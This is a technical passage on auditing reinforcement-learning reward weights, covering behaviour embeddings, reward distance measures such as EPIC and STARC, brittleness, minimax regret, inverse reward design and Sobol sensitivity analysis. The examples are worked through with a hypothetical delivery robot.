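An embedding is a short list of numbers that a neural network, the encoder, computes from a whole trajectory (the sequence of states and actions in one run). Similar trajectories get similar numbers, so the auditor can compare behaviour without naming events in advance. Mone and colleagues used embeddings to look for policies that are neighbours on the Pareto front but behave very differently. They took their encoder from *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In training, it processes each trajectory twice, with different parts of the network randomly switched off, and learns to place the two results close together and away from those of other trajectories. Mone's team recorded 50 trajectories per policy, reduced each to three numbers and averaged these for each policy.

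The first two tasks had known right answers. In both, a submarine on a grid trades the value of the treasure it reaches against the time it takes. In the Smooth task, the treasures lie along a descending curve and become more valuable further along it, so neighbouring policies on the Pareto front follow similar paths. In the Left-Right task, treasures on both sides of the starting point offer similar returns, and neighbouring policies can head in opposite directions.

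For each pair of neighbouring policies, Mone and colleagues compared the distance between their behaviours with the distance between their returns. A high ratio of behavioural distance to return distance means that the two policies look interchangeable on the Pareto front but behave differently. In the Left-Right task, the first two policies were very close in returns but far apart in behaviour, while the second and third were furthest apart in returns but closest in behaviour.

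Two scores, trustworthiness and continuity, summarise a whole set of policies by comparing each policy's two nearest neighbours in behaviour with its two nearest neighbours in returns. Trustworthiness falls when neighbours in behaviour are not neighbours in returns. Continuity falls when neighbours in returns are not neighbours in behaviour, which should worry an auditor more. A score of 1 means that the neighbourhoods match.

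| Task | Trustworthiness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|
| Left-Right submarine | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Smooth submarine | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Hopper | 0.945 | 0.951 |

A hand-made description of the submarine's path, which counts moves down and net moves to the right, gave similar results (0.57 and 0.50 for Left-Right, 1.00 for both scores in Smooth), so the encoder does not explain the low scores. The low scores come from only a handful of policies, however.

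HalfCheetah and Hopper are simulated robots. HalfCheetah trades speed against effort, and Hopper, which has one leg, trades forward progress, jump height and effort. Training with many different weight settings produced 80 policies for HalfCheetah and 160 for Hopper. Some neighbouring policies on Hopper's front move quite differently, even though the summary scores for both robots are close to 1, which might suggest that returns are a good guide to behaviour. Policy 50 lunges forward with large, abrupt actions, while policy 51 stays upright with smaller, smoother ones. Policy 83 makes aggressive jumps that often throw it off balance, while policy 84 moves cautiously. A score averaged over 160 policies can stay high despite a few such pairs, so an auditor has to look at the pairs individually. For HalfCheetah, the researchers watched videos of the pair they had picked out and found any difference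 too subtle to notice easily.

Embedding distances are hard to interpret because they have no natural unit. Consecutive policies in the submarine's Smooth task are equally far apart in the hand-made description, but the encoder's distances between them ranged from 0.2 to 0.55. Distances reached about 2 in Hopper and about 0.3 in HalfCheetah, which is no larger than the encoder's error on the submarine. Mone and colleagues also tried simpler encoders, which gave comparable summary scores but less stable distances.

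Mone and colleagues leave the analyst to judge whether a flagged difference matters. They acknowledge that they tuned the encoder by hand and that, with three goals, their way of ordering policies as consecutive neighbours is only a heuristic. The study is also limited as evidence about reward weights. It measures how close policies are in returns, and policies with similar returns may come from quite different weights. All the policies for each robot also came from a single training run, so chance may explain part of the contrast between policies 50 and 51. Mone and colleagues suggest that designers can use flagged pairs to spot reward functions in which a marginal change would shift behaviour disproportionately. To confirm such a case, an auditor would have to compare policies whose weights are close and repeat the training with other seeds.

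### How averages hide a jump

Suppose each training run of the delivery robot ends at either policy A, which makes 10 deliveries, or policy B, which makes 7. Suppose also that the share of runs ending at B rises from 10% at w = 0.9 to 50% near w = 1 and 90% at w = 1.1. Mean deliveries then fall from 9.7 to 8.5 to 7.3. A plot of the means shows a gentle slope, although no run produces any of these values.

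Real training runs can split in this way. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports 1,000 agents trained with the same algorithm and settings on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car has to climb a hill. The mean return was about −425, but most agents scored around −450 and a minority around −250. More runs would only have made the mean more precise. As an alternative, the paper describes tolerance intervals, which give the range that contains, say, 90% of the agents an algorithm would produce. For the robot near w = 1, that range would be 7 to 10 however many runs the auditor added. It would not reveal the gap in the middle, so the auditor should plot every run.

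Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found a similar pattern when they varied the size of a language model. They trained small models to add numbers, using hundreds of seeds, and tested them on longer numbers than those in training. At many sizes, the models formed two clusters, depending on whether they could add the longer numbers. The most common result jumped at a certain size, while the mean changed more smoothly. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous error score, so a pass/fail cut-off does not explain them. In an audit of reward weights, each agent could likewise fall firmly into one pattern of behaviour, with only the probability of each pattern changing gradually. Anyone who reports a smooth change should therefore specify whether they mean a change in the mean, the probability or the individual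 agent.

Chance can also make an ineffective change in the reward look effective. Mendi and Bent trained a model to make correct decisions about when to speak, and then trained it again with a 30% bonus for correct decisions that depended on its written reasoning. They used three seeds for each reward and measured how much the content of the reasoning influenced the decision. Without the bonus the results were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and with it they were +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. Comparing only the second seeds would have shown a large increase, while comparing only the third would have shown a decrease. Mendi and Bent conclude that each training run, rather than each test item, should count as one piece of evidence.

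Sorting runs into strategy categories makes it easy to see when they have learned different strategies. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) lists the final policy from each of 20 runs on a small test problem. Fourteen runs learned the desired policy, and the other six learned four different policies between them. For the delivery robot, an auditor could count the fast, careful and parked robots at each weight. Categories also require cut-offs, so the auditor should keep the full distribution of the underlying numbers too.

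Averaging over a single policy's trajectories can also hide differences in behaviour. A submarine that goes left in half its trajectories and right in the other half has an average sideways movement of zero, the same as one that goes straight down. Recording each trajectory separately distinguishes the two.

### How far apart are two rewards?

To call a change in behaviour disproportionate, an auditor needs a measure of how much the reward changed. The difference between the weights is a poor measure because it depends on the units of the components. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that comparing the rewards number by number does not work either. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 changes its values a lot without changing how it ranks policies, and a very small reward is numerically close to its negative, which ranks policies in the opposite order.

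Potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for some function Φ called the potential, also changes the numbers but not the optimal policy. Suppose Φ is minus the number of blocks between the robot and its customer, and γ = 1. The robot then gains 1 point for each block it moves closer and loses 1 for each block it moves away. If it starts five blocks away, it collects a total of 5 extra points by the time it arrives, whichever route it takes, so the added reward cannot change which route is best. If the designer rewarded moves towards the customer but forgot to penalise moves away, the robot could earn points indefinitely by driving back and forth. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known bugs to additions that do not come from a potential. They also proved that no other kind of addition is guaranteed to preserve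 the optimal policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

Potential shaping can still change an agent's behaviour if training stops before the agent has finished learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms, shaping has the same effect as starting the agent with different estimates of its action values.

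Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, devised a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores both scaling and potential shaping and requires no training. It first converts each reward R to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. Raising the potential of state s by 1 lowers the first term by 1 and raises the average of −R(s, A, S′) by 1, so the shaping cancels out. EPIC then computes the correlation c between the two standardised rewards over a chosen sample of transitions (moves from one state to another). The distance is √((1 − c)/2), which lies between 0 and 1.

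The standard form of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of its components' standard forms, so an auditor who knows how much each standardised component varies and how they correlate can calculate the distance between any two weightings. For example, if deliveries and breakages are uncorrelated and vary equally, the rewards with w = 0.99 and w = 1.01 are only 0.005 apart.

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that account for the environment's dynamics. They ignore scaling and shaping. They also ignore how a reward is spread over the possible next states, as long as the average for each action stays the same. Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

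### Why close rewards can produce different behaviour

EPIC and STARC come with guarantees about scores. For EPIC, take the best policy for reward R₂ and score it under R₁. Its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best policy for R₁, is at most

16K‖R₁‖D / (1 − γ)

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R₁‖ is the overall size of the reward and K reflects how much more often the optimal policies make certain transitions than the sample does. The bound can be very loose. With ten states, four actions and a uniform sample, K can be as high as 400, and at γ = 0.99 the bound is then 640,000 times ‖R₁‖D.

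STARC's guarantee covers any two policies, optimal or not. If R₂ ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, then switching from π₁ to π₂ lowers the score under R₁ by at most a constant times the STARC distance times the full range of scores. For some such pair of policies, the loss is also at least another constant times that distance times that range. In an experiment with 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, Skalse and colleagues found that regret had a correlation of 0.856 with a STARC distance and 0.778 with EPIC.

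Estimates in larger environments are less reliable. On a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated the STARC distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it at about 0.9, although the true distance is 0. The estimates still ranked the rewards sensibly, with 1.26 for a reward that added a second target and 1.71 for the original reward reversed. EPIC needs a sample that covers most transitions. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, note that a 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. They propose a distance designed for such gaps, and object that estimating the value of states, as STARC requires, can take nearly as much computation as training.

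Even an exact reward distance with a tight bound on regret would not guarantee similar behaviour. A robot trained at w = 1.01 learns policy B. At w = 0.99, B scores 6.01 and the best policy, A, scores 6.04, so B's regret is only 0.03, but B makes three fewer deliveries than A. A bound on regret therefore does not rule out a very different policy near a switching point. At exactly w = 1, two training runs with the same reward, and so a reward distance of zero, could end at different policies.

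Rewards that are far apart can also produce the same behaviour. Gleave and colleagues imagine an agent that can reach states A, B and C. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent's reward ranks C above B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants. If A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's last choice. An auditor who recorded behaviour only while A was available would find no difference between the two rewards.

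## Brittle specifications and regions of disagreement

A small distance between two rewards does not guarantee similar behaviour, so an auditor has to compare the policies themselves. One way is to start from the chosen weights w₀, consider every setting within a radius r, and find the one whose policy behaves most differently:

B(w₀, r) = max d(π_w₀, π_w), over all w within distance r of w₀

Here π_w is the policy that training on w produces, and d is the distance between two policies on the chosen behaviour measure. A specification is brittle at w₀ if B is large even though r is small. Whether it counts as brittle therefore depends on the radius, the units of the weights and the behaviour measure.

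For the delivery robot at w₀ = 0.95, with d as the difference in daily deliveries, B is 0 when r = 0.04 but 3 when r = 0.06, because the larger neighbourhood includes weights above 1. Since B never decreases as r grows, a large enough radius makes almost any specification look brittle. The distance from w₀ to the nearest weight at which behaviour changes materially is more informative. It is 0.05 in this example and 1 at w₀ = 2.

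B can also be large without a jump. In the version of the example where the best number of deliveries is 10/w, a radius of 1 around w₀ = 2 gives B = 5, more than the jump at w = 1 produces. Shrinking the radius to 0.1 cuts B to about 0.26, whereas a jump keeps its full size as long as the neighbourhood includes it.

The verdict also changes with the units. If the designer counts breakages in tens, the weight 0.95 becomes 9.5 and the switching point moves from 1 to 10, so a radius of 0.1 no longer reaches it. Percentage changes avoid this problem, but they give different answers from absolute ones. Policy B is best for w between 1 and 7, and the setting furthest from both ends is 4 in absolute terms but √7, or about 2.6, in percentage terms. Percentage changes also cannot move a weight of zero. The best radius usually matches the designer's uncertainty. If the right weight could be anything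 from 0.8 to 1.2, the auditor should search that range.

The choice of behaviour measure can also reverse the conclusion about whether a specification is brittle. An auditor who records only whether the robot leaves the depot will find B = 0 at w₀ = 0.95, even with a radius of 5. For trained agents, the auditor should also compare B with the differences in behaviour between training seeds at w₀.

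### A margin within which the optimal policy cannot change

In a small environment, an auditor can prove that a radius is safe without training any neighbours. Let g be the smallest lead that the best action has over the second best in any state. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) includes a proof that the optimal policy stays the same as long as every reward changes by less than

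g(1 − γ)/2

The proof uses the earlier bound that a reward change of at most δ per step moves any action value by at most δ/(1 − γ). If δ is below g(1 − γ)/2, every action value moves by less than g/2. Even if the best action loses almost g/2 and the next-best action gains almost g/2, the best action stays slightly ahead. With g = 1 and γ = 0.99, δ must be below 0.005. The designer can therefore change the weight of a component whose size never exceeds 1 per step by anything less than 0.005 without changing which action is best.

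This margin is very conservative, partly because the proof allows one action to gain value while the other loses it, whereas raising a penalty lowers the value of both. If the robot's choice between A and B at w = 0.9 is treated as a single decision (γ = 0), A leads by 0.3, so the margin on rewards is 0.15. Since A breaks four parcels, the guarantee covers changes in w below 0.0375, but the switching point is 0.1 away. When a reward component never changes sign, changing its weight shrinks the lead by at most δ/(1 − γ), which doubles the margin and raises the guaranteed range to 0.075.

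The bound also assumes that the component can reach its maximum at every step. A crash that ends the run can happen only once, so a change in its weight is never multiplied by 100. By the same argument, when g = 1, the weight can then change by up to 0.5 instead of 0.005.

Another reason for caution is that g is the smallest lead in any state, including states the robot never visits. In the earlier example of two equally good streets, g is 0 and the guarantee disappears, even though the breakage weight does not affect the choice. Randomly perturbing the rewards to break such ties does not restore a useful guarantee. The same paper quotes a result for adding a random bonus between 0 and ω to the reward for each action in each state. With probability at least 1 − p, the smallest lead is then at least ωp(1 − γ)/(3SA²), where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. For ten states, four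 actions, ω = 1, p = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this bound is about two millionths, and the resulting margin is about 10⁻⁸. The true lead will usually be larger, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

The margin is too generous in one respect, because it assumes the true action values are known. Estimation errors can shrink the lead just as reward changes can, so an auditor who estimates g = 1 from values accurate only to within 0.5 cannot guarantee any margin. The guarantee also does not cover a trained agent that has not reached the optimal policy.

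### Disagreement over weights and over situations

Brittleness concerns one setting and its neighbours, but to study disagreement the auditor starts from a set W of weightings that informed people could defend, which need not be close together.

A region of disagreement over weights is a part of weight space in which defensible weightings have different best policies. If any w from 0.8 to 1.2 is defensible, that range contains such a region, because fast driving is best for weights below 1 and careful driving is best for weights above 1. The range from 2 to 6 contains none. A region of disagreement over situations is the set of states in which at least two weightings in W have different best actions.

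The two regions can differ greatly in size. If W runs from 6 to 8, half of that range favours careful driving and half favours staying in the depot, but those policies might differ only in what the robot does in the depot each morning. If W runs from 0.8 to 1.01, only about 5% of the range favours careful driving over fast driving, but the two may differ at nearly every junction.

The situations in which two reward weightings lead to different behaviour are easier to find when the policies have a simple structure. Suppose the robot returns to charge when its battery falls below 20% under one weighting and below 30% under another. Its behaviour then differs between 20% and 30%. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* argues that how hard it is to reconstruct such a policy by querying it depends on the complexity of its boundaries, not on the number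 of states. With 1,000 battery levels and a single threshold, repeatedly halving the interval finds the boundary in about ten queries. A neural network policy can have isolated exceptions that such a search would miss.

A specification can be brittle even when nobody disagrees about it. Suppose a contract sets the penalty for a broken parcel at exactly w₀ = 0.98 deliveries. The specification is brittle because 1.01 would produce different driving, but nobody defends 1.01. People can also disagree when neither of their preferred settings is brittle. If managers defend w = 0.5 and customers defend w = 4, both settings are far from a switching point, but the first produces fast driving and the second careful driving.

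### Cases that test the definitions

A specification can be stable and still be wrong at every weighting tested. In the earlier self-driving example, crashing outscores staying parked at every penalty below 5, so an audit of penalties from 1 to 4 would find no brittleness and no disagreement. Extending the search past 5 would expose the error. But if the designer never listed crashes as a component, varying the listed weights would not expose it, however wide the search.

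A brittle specification can also be working as intended. Suppose the robot gains 2 points by crossing a railway line while the barrier is down and loses p points for doing so. The designer wants it to wait, with no compromise between waiting and crossing, so its behaviour should switch completely at p = 2. An audit would correctly call p = 2.1 brittle, but smoothing the switch with randomness would be a bad remedy, because at p = 3 and a temperature of 1 the robot would still cross 27% of the time. Raising p to 10 cuts that to about 0.03% and moves the specification far from the switching point.

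The third case is a weight that has no effect, although its designer thinks it matters. Suppose the designer adds a penalty for noise, but every policy the robot can learn is equally noisy. Changing the noise weight then has no effect, which an auditor could mistake for reassuring stability. Changing the breakage weight between 2 and 6 also has no effect, but that is because policy B is clearly best in that range. To tell these cases apart, the auditor can vary one weight at a time, from zero to far beyond its plausible range. Only the breakage weight will eventually change the robot's behaviour. The auditor should also report each weight separately, because B(w₀, r) is a maximum over all directions, so one influential weight can determine its value even when another has no effect.

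The result also depends on the test environment. If some routes in another city are quieter than others, the noise weight could decide which one the robot takes.

### Choosing the policy with the smallest worst regret

When defensible weightings lead to different policies, the designer still has to choose one to deploy. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2012) study an imprecise-reward decision problem. The designer knows how the environment works but knows only that the right reward lies in some set, such as the set of rewards that fall within given upper and lower bounds for each action in each state.

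A policy's maximum regret is its largest regret under any reward in the set. The minimax-regret principle selects the policy whose maximum regret is smallest. The case for it rests on four premises:

1. The set contains the right reward.
2. The designer has no trustworthy probabilities for the rewards in the set. Otherwise she could maximise the average score.
3. A policy should be judged by its shortfall from what was achievable, not by its raw score.
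4. A shortfall of one point matters equally under every reward in the set.

The main alternative to minimax regret is the maximin principle, which selects the policy with the highest worst-case score. Regan and Boutilier consider it too conservative. In the robot example, if w could be anything from 0.8 to 8, maximin keeps the robot in the depot, because every other policy scores below zero at w = 8. But if the right weight is 0.8, staying there scores 6.8 points less than the best policy. Policy B never scores more than 1 point below the best, so minimax regret selects B.

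Minimax regret can also select a compromise that no weighted sum would. If w lies between 0.4 and 1.6, A and B each have a maximum regret of 1.8, while D's is 1.2. A designer who rules out randomising would choose D, but tossing a coin between A and B lowers the maximum regret to 0.9. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) likewise gives an example with uncertain rewards in which the policy with the best worst case chooses at random with probability one half.

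This choice depends on treating points under different rewards as comparable. Suppose the designer rescales the weights on deliveries and breakages so that they sum to 1. This divides each score by 1 + w and leaves the best policy for every weighting unchanged. But A's maximum regret is now 0.69 and D's is 0.86, so minimax regret selects A. An auditor can therefore set the sum of the weights freely when looking for optimal policies, but not when comparing regret between weightings.

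The choice also depends on the most extreme rewards in the set. With the original scaling, raising the upper limit on w from 1.6 leaves the choice at D until the limit passes 2, when it switches to B. The designer may be as unsure of this limit as of the weight itself, and near 2 a small change in the limit can change the choice. This makes minimax regret less effective against brittleness, although it still bounds the regret over any set of rewards the designer can defend.

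A designer may need to know surprisingly little about the reward to find a good policy. Regan and Boutilier tested a procedure that selects the questions most likely to reduce regret, each about whether a particular reward is above a given value. In random environments with 50 unknown rewards, it found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, while the combined width of the reward intervals was still 67.8% of its original size. In a simulated problem of allocating resources to servers, regret was almost zero after questions about only 12% of the 900 combinations of state and action. Most of the remaining uncertainty had no effect on which policy was best. However, the simulated users always answered correctly, and real designers might not.

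Finding the policy can take a lot of computation. Regan and Boutilier's exact method was practical only for small environments, though an approximation was much faster, with an average error well under 10%. When the list of candidate rewards is short and the agent can randomise, their formulation becomes a linear program, which standard software can solve efficiently. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) proves that the problem is NP-hard if the agent cannot randomise and the environment's dynamics can also vary, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

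### Treating the written reward as evidence

Minimax regret requires a set of plausible rewards, but designers usually write only one. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that the agent treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one.

Their first premise is that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environments they have in mind. If w* stands for the intended weights and w̃ for the written ones, the probability of writing w̃ is proportional to

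exp(β × S)

where S is the score, under w*, of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training environment. The number β represents how skilled the designer is. Combining this with a prior, meaning the probability of each possible w* before seeing w̃, gives a distribution over intended rewards.

Two written rewards that produce the same behaviour in training therefore give the robot the same evidence about the intended reward. If the robot optimises exactly, weights of 2 and 6 both lead to policy B, so it should draw the same conclusion from either. Any intended weight under which B is a good policy remains plausible.

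The other premise is that in new situations where the plausible rewards differ, the agent should act cautiously, for instance by choosing the plan with the best worst-case score. Maximising the average over plausible rewards would not make it cautious, because this is equivalent to using a single mean reward, which ignores the uncertainty. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example with a tile whose reward the agent does not know. Using the mean reward, the agent valued crossing the tile at 8.0 and going round at 5.2, so it crossed. When it subtracted two standard deviations, the value of crossing fell to 2.7 and the agent went round.

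Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their proposal in Lavaland, a grid on which a robot has to reach a target. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the designer's reward did not mention lava. The test map was 5% lava. No lava weight could have affected behaviour in training, so the robot could not infer one from the written reward. A robot that literally followed the written reward often drove through lava, while a second robot that used inverse reward design and worst-case planning mostly avoided it. The lava cells were a region of disagreement over situations, and the second robot found it without anyone listing the rival weightings.

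In a harder version, the robot received 50 noisy numbers per cell and had no lava detector. Inverse reward design still worked well when the designer's reward used those numbers directly. All methods did worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The experiments used small grids and a linear reward, and inverse reward design had to solve a planning problem repeatedly.

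The evidence for the premise about designers is mixed. Designers mostly tune rewards by watching trained agents, which fits the premise well. But the Lunar Lander participants who saw only recalculated returns wrote rewards that were poor evidence of what they wanted, even in the training environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of designers' mistakes is simple and omits systematic bias.

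Another objection is that such an agent may be too cautious. An agent that avoids unfamiliar terrain will avoid lava, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that it will also avoid a giant pot of gold. *UBP2* (2026) tested a similar rule on agents that plan with a reward learned from preferences. When the agents avoided uncertain plans at test time, success fell from 86.2% to 51.0% on one simulated robot task and from 77.7% to 30.8% on another. On a third it fell only slightly, from 89.5% to 85.9%, and the standard errors for the cautious agents were large. The paper suggests that its uncertainty estimates are useful for exploration but are not a reliable measure of risk. The experiment is therefore evidence against caution based on unreliable risk estimates more than against caution in general.

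Cautious planning also needs a reference point. When w could be either 0.8 or 1.2, policy B has a better worst-case score than A (5.8 against 5.2). If the robot instead measures every score relative to A, A always scores 0 and B scores −0.6 in the worst case, so the robot chooses A. If it measures relative to B, it chooses B. In Lavaland, the average behaviour from training worked best as the reference, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the right reference to depend on the situation.

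The agent also cannot infer a reward that its prior excludes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which terrain is described by its colour values, and there may be no weighted sum of red, green and blue that expresses what the designer wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, makes few assumptions about the possible intended rewards but still needs a prior over them.

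### When more data will not settle the matter

Both methods assume that one right reward exists and that the designer or the agent is uncertain about it. If so, asking more questions can narrow the possibilities. But if residents want the robot to drive carefully and shopkeepers want it to drive fast, more questions will establish each group's weighting more precisely without bringing the two weightings closer together.

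Even one person may have no settled weighting of the goals. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) lets people comparing two behaviours answer that they are incomparable, as well as preferring one or calling them equally good. In the paper's account, this can be a rational answer when each behaviour is better on a different goal, as with A and B. Discarding such comparisons, as is common, loses evidence about where the goals conflict. Collecting more of these answers would show where the region of disagreement lies but would not remove it.

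One alternative, used in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025), is to ask for each comparison under a stated weighting of the objectives, because the same two behaviours can rank differently under different weights. This helps an agent learn what each weighting implies, but someone still has to choose the weighting.

Another option is to prepare several policies and select one when the circumstances of use become known. Lutz and colleagues found that going from one policy to two gave the largest reduction in maximum regret across their benchmarks, and in two cases eliminated it. Most of those benchmarks varied the environment, such as the position of holes or the strength of the wind, though one varied the costs of labour and materials. Two depots that disagree about breakages could each use their own policy, but residents and shopkeepers who share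 a street with one robot would first have to agree on whose weighting should apply.

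## Global sensitivity analysis applied to reward weights

A designer with eight reward weights cannot try every combination, so a search for brittle settings or regions of disagreement has to be limited to a chosen few. Scientists who model the climate, diseases or the economy face the same problem with uncertain inputs, and have developed sensitivity analysis to deal with it. In *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019) distinguish it from uncertainty analysis, which measures how much a model's output varies when its inputs vary. Sensitivity analysis divides that variation among the inputs. To apply these methods to an agent, the auditor treats the reward weights as the inputs, training a policy as one run of the model, and a behaviour measure as the output.

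### Why varying one weight at a time fails

In one-at-a-time analysis, the auditor changes one input, records the output, and returns the input to its baseline before changing the next. *ProSR* tested its two reward weights this way, and *MAT-Agent* (2025), which uses software agents to tune the training of image classifiers, tested four. The results are easy to interpret because any difference must come from the one weight that changed or from chance. Saltelli and colleagues mention other attractions: modellers trust their baseline, and a model is more likely to crash when many inputs change together.

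However, the method misses interactions. Suppose the delivery robot can take on two extra jobs, collecting returned parcels and photographing doorsteps. Collecting earns w₁ points and photographing earns w₂, but each job loses 0.5 points for energy use, so the best policy includes a job only if its weight exceeds 0.5. The robot gets home before dark if it does one extra job, but doing both makes it drive at night, which the reward does not score.

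If the designer's weights are (0.25, 0.25), raising either one alone, even to 1, does not produce night driving. An auditor who varied one weight at a time would conclude that neither weight affects night driving, although a quarter of all settings with both weights between 0 and 1 produce it. Starting from (0.75, 0.75), the auditor would conclude that both weights matter, and starting from (0.25, 0.75), that only w₁ does.

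The problem gets worse with more weights. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010) introduced a geometric argument that Saltelli and colleagues repeat. If the settings of three inputs form a cube with the baseline at its centre, moving one input at a time reaches the middle of each face but never a corner. Every point visited lies in the largest ball that fits inside the cube, and that ball fills 52% of the cube's volume. In ten dimensions the ball fills only 0.25%, and the audit visits just ten lines inside it.

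These percentages can mislead, because a random sample of points doesn't fill any volume either. The main weakness of a one-at-a-time design is that it never moves two inputs away from the baseline together, so adding points along the same lines cannot reveal an interaction. The design is adequate when the output is linear in the inputs. This holds for rescoring a fixed policy, whose score is linear in the reward weights, but the behaviour of retrained agents is rarely linear in them.

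For optimal policies, one-at-a-time steps provide slightly more information than usual. Suppose the auditor fixes one weight, varies k others one at a time, and finds that the same policy is optimal at both ends of each weight's range. By convexity, that policy is also optimal throughout the diamond-shaped solid whose corners are those end points. This solid takes up 1/k! of the box of possible settings, or a sixth for three varied weights but less than one part in three million for ten.

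One-at-a-time analysis is common even in prominent work. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields and report in their abstract that 42% failed to explore the input space properly. In their detailed results, they classify 34% of the papers as one-at-a-time, 41% as global and 25% as unclear or lacking a sensitivity analysis. In their conclusion, they give figures from just over 20% to 65%, depending on how strictly one judges the unclear cases. Some of the reviewers helped develop the global methods they recommend, but only 7% of the models were clearly linear, so their concern about one-at-a-time analysis seems justified.

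*AirNav* (2026), on drones that navigate by instructions in ordinary language, varied two of its five reward weights together, using all nine combinations of 0.5, 1 and 2. Success rates differed by at most 1.5 percentage points. A grid like this can detect an interaction between the two weights. The researchers did not vary the other three because an earlier test, which compared versions of the reward with different components, had found their effects small. That test does not rule out larger effects when the two main weights are far from their defaults.

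### Morris screening

Morris screening, which the statistician Max Morris published in 1991, repeats one-at-a-time steps from many random starting points. The auditor draws a random setting, changes one weight by an amount Δ, then changes another without resetting the first, and continues until every weight has changed once. Each step gives an elementary effect:

EEᵢ = (Y after the step − Y before the step) / Δ

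Here Y is the behaviour measure and i is the weight that changed. A path through k weights requires k + 1 policies, so ten paths through eight weights require 90.

For each weight, the auditor calculates the mean absolute value of its effects and the standard deviation of those effects. A small mean suggests that the weight has little influence. A large standard deviation shows that the weight's effect depends on the starting point, either because it interacts with another weight or because the response to it is nonlinear. Screening cannot distinguish between the two.

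In the night-driving example, let Y be 1 if the robot drives at night and 0 otherwise, and let Δ = 0.5, so that every step moves a weight across 0.5. A step has an effect of size 2 if the other weight is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The mean size is 1 for both weights, so screening detects the influence that the one-at-a-time audit missed.

Small steps often miss sudden changes in behaviour. If behaviour switches when one weight passes 0.5, a randomly placed step of 0.01 has about a 1% chance of crossing that point, and ten such steps have about a 90% chance of all missing it. Measures that average derivatives are even worse, because the derivative is zero everywhere except at the switch. *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a derivative-based measure to rank the physical parameters that affect trained controllers. A cart's damping ranked ninth with one controller and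 fifth with another. Derivatives are better suited to a mechanical system that responds smoothly to damping than to an agent that switches policies.

### First-order and total Sobol indices

Sobol indices measure influence as a share of variance. Suppose the auditor draws each weight independently from its own range. The first-order index of weight i is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | wᵢ]) / Var(Y)

The numerator measures how much the average of Y, taken over all the other weights, varies as wᵢ changes. Saltelli and colleagues explain Sᵢ as the fraction by which the variance of Y would fall, on average, if one could fix wᵢ. The total index also includes interactions:

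Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | w₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y)

Here w₋ᵢ means all the weights except wᵢ, so Tᵢ is the share of variance that remains, on average, after fixing all the others.

If Tᵢ is 0, the auditor can fix weight i anywhere in its range without affecting Y. In theory, Tᵢ should be 0 for a weight on potential-based shaping, which cannot change the optimal policy. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023) varied the weights on both potential-based and ordinary shaping rewards from 0.1 to 10 times their original values. Learning was much more consistent across these weights when the shaping was potential-based. Large weights on the ordinary terms, especially on one that rewarded staying upright, made the robot sacrifice its main goals.

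In the night-driving example, with both weights uniform between 0 and 1, the robot drives at night in a quarter of settings, so Var(Y) = 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. The average of Y is 0 when w₁ is below 0.5 and 1/2 when it is above. The variance of that average is 1/16, and dividing by 3/16 gives S₁ = 1/3. The total index uses the variance that remains when w₂ is fixed. If w₂ is above 0.5, Y depends on w₁ and has variance 1/4, but if w₂ is below 0.5, Y is always 0. The average remaining variance is therefore 1/8, and dividing by 3/16 gives T₁ = 2/3. The indices for w₂ are the same. The two first-order indices add up to 2/3, and the remaining third of the variance is due to the interaction between the weights.

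Puy, Becker and colleagues (2022), in *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*, describe the usual way to estimate these indices:

1. Draw two tables, A and B, each containing N random weight settings.
2. For each weight i, copy A and replace its column for weight i with the column from B.
3. Train a policy for every row of all k + 2 tables, which makes N(k + 2) policies.

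Each row of A differs from its altered copy only in weight i. An estimator by Jansen uses these pairs:

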